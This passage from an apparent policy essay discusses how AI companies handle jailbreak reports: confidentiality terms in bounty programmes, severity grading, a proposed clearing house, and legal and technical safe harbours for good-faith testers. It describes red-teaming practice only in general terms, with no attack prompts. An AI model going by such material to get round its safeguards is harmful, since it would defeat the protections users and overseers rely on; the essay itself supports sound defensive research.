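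The confidentiality agreements restrict researchers much more than coordinated disclosure does. The agreement for Anthropic's weapons programme covers "even resolved" jailbreaks, so a finder may have to stay silent after the problem is fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is also unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. They want agreements to keep harmful answers and full prompts secret, but to let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable delay. They also want researchers to be free to inform governments and other affected companies at any time.

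This seems a sensible division. An unskilled attacker needs the full prompts, while the public can judge a company's record from the class of jailbreak, how serious it was and how long the repair took. Both writers have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for their developers. But Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a company can accept reports of a dangerous kind of jailbreak without demanding permanent silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that programme is more open because the US government had reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over its cyber abilities, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it handled reports well.

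A company also grades the reports it receives, and may prefer not to admit that someone has found a serious jailbreak. Anthropic says there is no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, which is why it published its draft scale. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. They also propose a permanent clearing house that would grade reports, tell all affected companies at once and publish how long each took to respond.

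### Protection for good-faith testers

People who test a product without an invitation may break its terms of service by trying an attack. The company could close their account or even sue. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during research in the public interest. They also found that uncertainty led some researchers to show their findings only to close contacts and others to choose less sensitive topics.

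They proposed two kinds of safe harbour, meaning protection for people who follow agreed rules. A legal safe harbour is the company's promise not to sue testers. A technical one is its promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts, and to restore any it suspends by mistake. In return, testers must stay within the agreed scope, report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or looking at their data, and keep the details confidential for the agreed period.

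Criminals might claim to be researchers. The legal protection avoids much of this problem because it depends on what people did, and a fraudster who stole money couldn't show that they had followed the rules. Deciding whether to suspend an account is harder because the company has to do it while the suspicious activity is going on. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and other trusted organisations approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Another option is an open appeals process for suspended accounts.

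The protection is much weaker if the company alone decides who acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that right in 2024, and a company could use it against someone whose findings embarrassed it. A company's promise also can't prevent criminal charges, though the US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major foundation model developer offered comprehensive protection. Piao and colleagues found safe-harbour terms in 67 percent of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI flaws and in 18 percent of those that did not. These terms may not cover jailbreaks in programmes that exclude them.

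In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounties, published standard terms to protect people who test AI in good faith. CyberScoop reports that the terms are meant to cover research on unintended behaviour as well as ordinary security flaws. In the guidance for its general safe harbour, HackerOne says that a company and a researcher who disagree about good faith should look to common practice in security research. This is fairer than letting the company decide. But HackerOne's terms protect only people testing the products of companies that adopt them. In 2024, the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal asking Congress to create a safe harbour in law, which wouldn't depend on each company's consent.

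Without waiting for Congress, the email team could publish an address for reports about its own product, promise not to sue or ban testers who follow its rules, and accept reports of attacks that work only some of the time. It could also let finders tell the model's supplier immediately and publish after 90 days.
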